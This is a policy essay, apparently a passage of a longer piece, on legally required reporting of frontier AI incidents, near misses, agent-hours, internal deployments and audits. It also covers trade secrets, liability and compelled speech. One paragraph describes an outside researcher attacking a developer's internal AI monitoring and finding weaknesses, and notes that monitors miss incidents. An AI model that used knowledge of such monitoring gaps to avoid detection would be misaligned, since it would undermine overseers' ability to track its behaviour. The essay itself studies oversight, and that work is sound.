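For reports to show a trend, AI companies would have to apply the same definitions each time. Gailmard and colleagues recommend starting with a short list of severe events and revising it as the technology changes, much as California has repeatedly amended its data-breach law. After each revision, new counts can't be compared with old ones unless the reports contain enough detail to apply the old definition too. IIHS asked for similar detail in crash records, wanting each one to show which part of NHTSA's order it came under. Companies should also have to file a report when nothing has happened,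 which NHTSA no longer requires.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) includes usage trends and statistics, which could measure exposure, in the information that developers would give governments. A single usage total would not be enough, because a company could lower its incident rate just by adding harmless work, such as tidying spreadsheets. Separate totals for each type of task and level of access would show when this had happened.

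Reports must also cover unreleased models. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers report figures about the models they use for their own research, including scores on tests of AI research ability, the share of internal computing that goes to these models, and the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. They prefer regular reports to a section in the document that accompanies each new model, because much internal use is unrelated to any particular release.

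Under the proposal, a company would report every 90 days, or sooner if its internal use changed significantly. The fixed schedule is more useful for measuring a trend, because the company itself would decide which changes were significant. The method for calculating the computing share needs tightening, because it averages only the month before publication. That could leave two months of every quarter unmeasured and let a company schedule its work around the report.

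Tests also need some continuity. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that get new questions every month and others with secret questions, so that models can't learn the answers in training. Testers could keep the results comparable over time by running some older models on the new questions, as METR did when it revised its tasks.

Serious incidents are usually too rare to show a trend, so the reports would also need to cover near misses. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 for every harmful event. Suppose serious AI incidents rise from four in one year to eight in the next. Even if the risk had stayed the same, 12 incidents would split at least that unevenly about 39% of the time. At 300 near misses per serious incident, the first year would have 1,200, and a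 rise of about 8% would be enough to distinguish from chance.

Near-miss reports can show a trend in harm only if the ratio of near misses to harm stays steady and people remain equally willing to report them. Reporting near misses also adds work for companies, which is why NHTSA declined to include them in its crash order.

### Incidents per million agent-hours

Suppose a law requires a developer to report incidents involving its AI agents and the total time those agents work, measured in agent-hours (one agent working for one hour).

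| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | 20 million | 60 million |
| Reported incidents | 40 | 60 |
| Reported incidents per million agent-hours | 2 | 1 |
| Share of incidents the company detected, according to an audit | 80% | 40% |
| Estimated incidents | 50 | 150 |
| Estimated incidents per million agent-hours | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Incidents alone rise by half, which looks like growing danger. Dividing by agent-hours makes the agents look twice as safe. Then an auditor finds that the company detected 80% of incidents in the first year but only 40% in the second, perhaps because its staff couldn't keep up with three times as much work. The corrected rates are identical:

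Year 1: 40 / 0.8 / 20 = 2.5 per million

Year 2: 60 / 0.4 / 60 = 2.5 per million

The agents cause as many incidents per hour of work as before, but three times as many in total because they work three times as many hours.

To measure detection, an auditor could plant staged incidents in the company's records and see how many its monitors flag. Another way is to search the records independently. Say that in the second year the company finds 60 incidents, the auditor finds 50, and 20 of them are on both lists. The company found 20 of the auditor's 50, or 40%. If it found the same share of all incidents, the total is

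60 × 50 / 20 = 150

Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The method assumes the two searches are independent. If both tend to find the most blatant incidents, the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too low.

The corrected rates are also less precise than they look. If the auditor planted 100 incidents each year, chance variation could still put the second year's rate anywhere from 38% below the first year's to 61% above it (a 95% range). Planting 1,000 would only narrow that range to between a third below and a half above, because there are so few real incidents. Counting near misses as well would therefore help more than a bigger audit.

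Outsiders have begun to test this kind of monitoring. Charnock and colleagues describe how METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. His results show that the monitors miss things, but not what share they miss. To estimate that share and see whether it was changing, someone would have to repeat a standard set of attacks every year.

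### Which indicators the law should require

Almost all information about how far companies have automated AI research comes from what CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls "patchy, voluntary releases". OpenAI, which has published some of the most detailed figures, wants a law to change this, and wrote in September 2026 that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress toward recursive self-improvement.

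OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, proposes that developers share their measurements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal safety institute. Outside assessors certified by CAISI would periodically check the measurements using common methods, and a separate yearly audit would cover compliance with the safety rules.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, has a longer list of indicators. It includes how often people review or correct an AI system's work, how the best internal models compare with public ones, and how much each part of the development process contributes to progress. But the institute opposes a legal duty to publish these figures. It wants the law to require companies to report on risk management and incidents, and employees and industry bodies to persuade them to publish the rest.

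The institute's arguments support compulsory reporting. It considers the commercial and geopolitical sensitivity of the figures manageable and says the public interest in companies' research automation is extraordinary. Its reluctance may come from its general criteria for policy, which include not creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse. The risk of misuse is a reason to limit what officials may do with the figures, but not necessarily to leave them unpublished.

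OpenAI's support for a duty is conditional. It wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks, so companies might have fewer obligations in California than they do now. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the blueprint's obligations have to be met in a certain order, but the blueprint presents them as a list and doesn't state their prerequisites. For instance, companies can't file comparable reports on self-improvement until there is an agreed way to measure it, and OpenAI acknowledges that policymakers have no reliable way to measure it yet.

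For reports to show a trend, the law would have to require numbers. It could start with quantities that companies can already count, such as agent-hours and the computing power they spend on automated research. Charnock and colleagues identified four disclosures that they think would bring large benefits with little burden on companies, but three are descriptions, such as which safety measures a company uses. Only the fourth, the share of training changes that experts review, is a figure one could plot.

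### Cost and trade secrets

Filing reports takes fairly little staff time. NHTSA estimates that all the companies reporting under its crash order together spend 19,208 hours a year on it, roughly the work of ten full-time employees. The Commerce Department's estimate for its abandoned AI rule was about a quarter of that. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of reporting on internal models to come at the start, when a company has to list them all, but they didn't calculate that cost. Audits and repeated tests would cost considerably more than filling in forms.

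Governments also need money to use the reports they receive. Gailmard and colleagues put the 2024 budget of CAISI's predecessor at $10 million, and the Institute for Progress wants at least $84 million a year for CAISI. Duplicate reporting requirements waste money for both governments and companies. Wei and Heim count at least 45 US federal requirements for cybersecurity reporting, from 22 agencies, which makes the data hard to combine. A common form for California, New York and Illinois would reduce companies' costs and make the reports easier to compare.

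On trade secrets, Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, would give different information to different readers. Governments would learn how a company trains its models, while competitors and independent experts would see only information about risks and safeguards. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies could publish computing figures in a normalised form, such as an index. If agent-hours go from 100 to 180 on an index in three months, the doubling time is

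3 months × ln 2 / ln 1.8 ≈ 3.5 months

Anyone can calculate this without knowing how many hours either figure represents. The regulator would still need the real numbers to calculate a total across companies, and would have to protect those numbers from spies.

An index doesn't help if the growth itself must stay secret. Charnock and colleagues worry that a company might speed up its own automation if it learned that a competitor had moved a lot of computing power to internal research. Publishing the figures several months late would reduce that pressure but also give the public less warning.

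### Gaming and fear of liability

Companies have often exploited badly written reporting rules. Some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. When NHTSA's requests for documents about car defects were unclear, manufacturers gave misleading replies or denied that the defects affected safety. Wei and Heim mention one manufacturer that later recalled its cars for the defects NHTSA had identified.

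Kolt and colleagues, like Arnold and Llerena, worry that a duty to disclose safety tests gives AI developers a reason to test less. The obvious remedy is to require developers to run the tests as well as report the results, with penalties for misreporting and auditors to detect it.

Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since regulators could later hold their published statements against them. This seems too optimistic, because a false statement creates trouble for a company only if someone discovers the truth, and they also say that outsiders can find it hard to confirm reports about internal models. Regular outside access would be a stronger deterrent. Charnock and colleagues mention a first step in 2026, when METR examined the strongest internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a single report on risk.

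Honest companies may also leave incidents unreported if a report could lead to a lawsuit. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports could not be used in court. Kolt and colleagues suggest a safe harbour, which would shield companies from liability resulting from their reports. OpenAI's blueprint rejects "blanket safe harbors" for severe harms. The two positions are compatible if the law keeps the report itself out of court but lets victims sue on other evidence.

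It may also help to separate learning from punishment. Wei and Heim find that few reporting systems do both well. The Aviation Safety Reporting System works partly because NASA, which runs it, has no power over airlines. A state could send reports of serious AI harm to a regulator, and confidential reports of near misses to a body that can't fine anyone. Any legal protection should be in place before the series begins, because adding it later would probably make the number of reports jump.

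### Compelled speech and regulatory capture

American companies can also argue that a reporting duty violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts are more lenient towards rules that require purely factual and uncontroversial information about a company's own services, a standard the Supreme Court set in *Zauderer* in 1985. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The court thought the law probably compelled companies to express opinions on controversial subjects.

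By that reasoning, a requirement to report agent-hours or crashes should be legally safer than a requirement to explain whether a risk is acceptable. The reporting requirements most useful for showing a trend may therefore be the easiest to defend in court. Requirements to report incidents fall in between, because a company has to judge whether an event meets the definition. Court rulings on social media rules do not settle how judges would treat AI reporting requirements.

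Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Dario Amodei's November 2026 proposals for AI legislation "regulatory capture", which usually means that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage. The proposals went well beyond reporting to include outside testing and government power to block risky training. Such rules could burden a small company much more than a large one.

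Sacks has a point about incentives, and Gailmard and colleagues also note that companies may lobby for regulation to protect themselves from potential competitors. But a duty to report a few numbers is a weak barrier to entry, especially if it applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as California's heavier duties do. Large companies are more likely to capture the process by choosing indicators that make them look good. Officials could guard against this by choosing the indicators themselves and publishing the methods.

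### Voluntary disclosure and government tests

Voluntary reporting avoids most of these legal problems, and its success in aviation makes it attractive. Railways copied the aviation system with much less success. NASA runs both, but only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies joined the railway version, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim suspect that AI developers would behave more like the railways. Competition makes developers reluctant to share information, and they have almost no labour unions, which help to run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes.

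No company wants to be the only one that publishes figures on automated research, so Sarma and colleagues suggest joint industry commitments or information-sharing arranged by the government. Kolt and colleagues would give safety information only to developers that contributed some of their own, and would also require companies to pay a deposit, returned in stages if they took part in good faith. OpenAI now says that voluntary commitments are not enough for AI-accelerated development.

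A series of voluntary reports can also mislead because companies choose when to take part. Suppose ten companies of the same size start with the same incident rate, which then rises by 20% at five of them and falls by 20% at the other five. If only the second five publish, the industry's incident rate appears to have fallen by 20%, although the overall rate has not changed.

Government testing deals with that problem for capability and safeguards, because one agency can run the same tests on every model without relying on the companies' own scores. But tests can't show how many people use a model, what they use it for or how often it has caused harm. Testing also depends on access, which Britain's AI Security Institute lost for 17 days in September 2026.

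OpenAI's blueprint would make CAISI's tests compulsory for the most capable models before their public release. It adds the periodic assessments because such tests may not show governments how capabilities change over time. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. This protects developers from delays at CAISI, but it could leave gaps in the series of test results when new models were arriving fastest.
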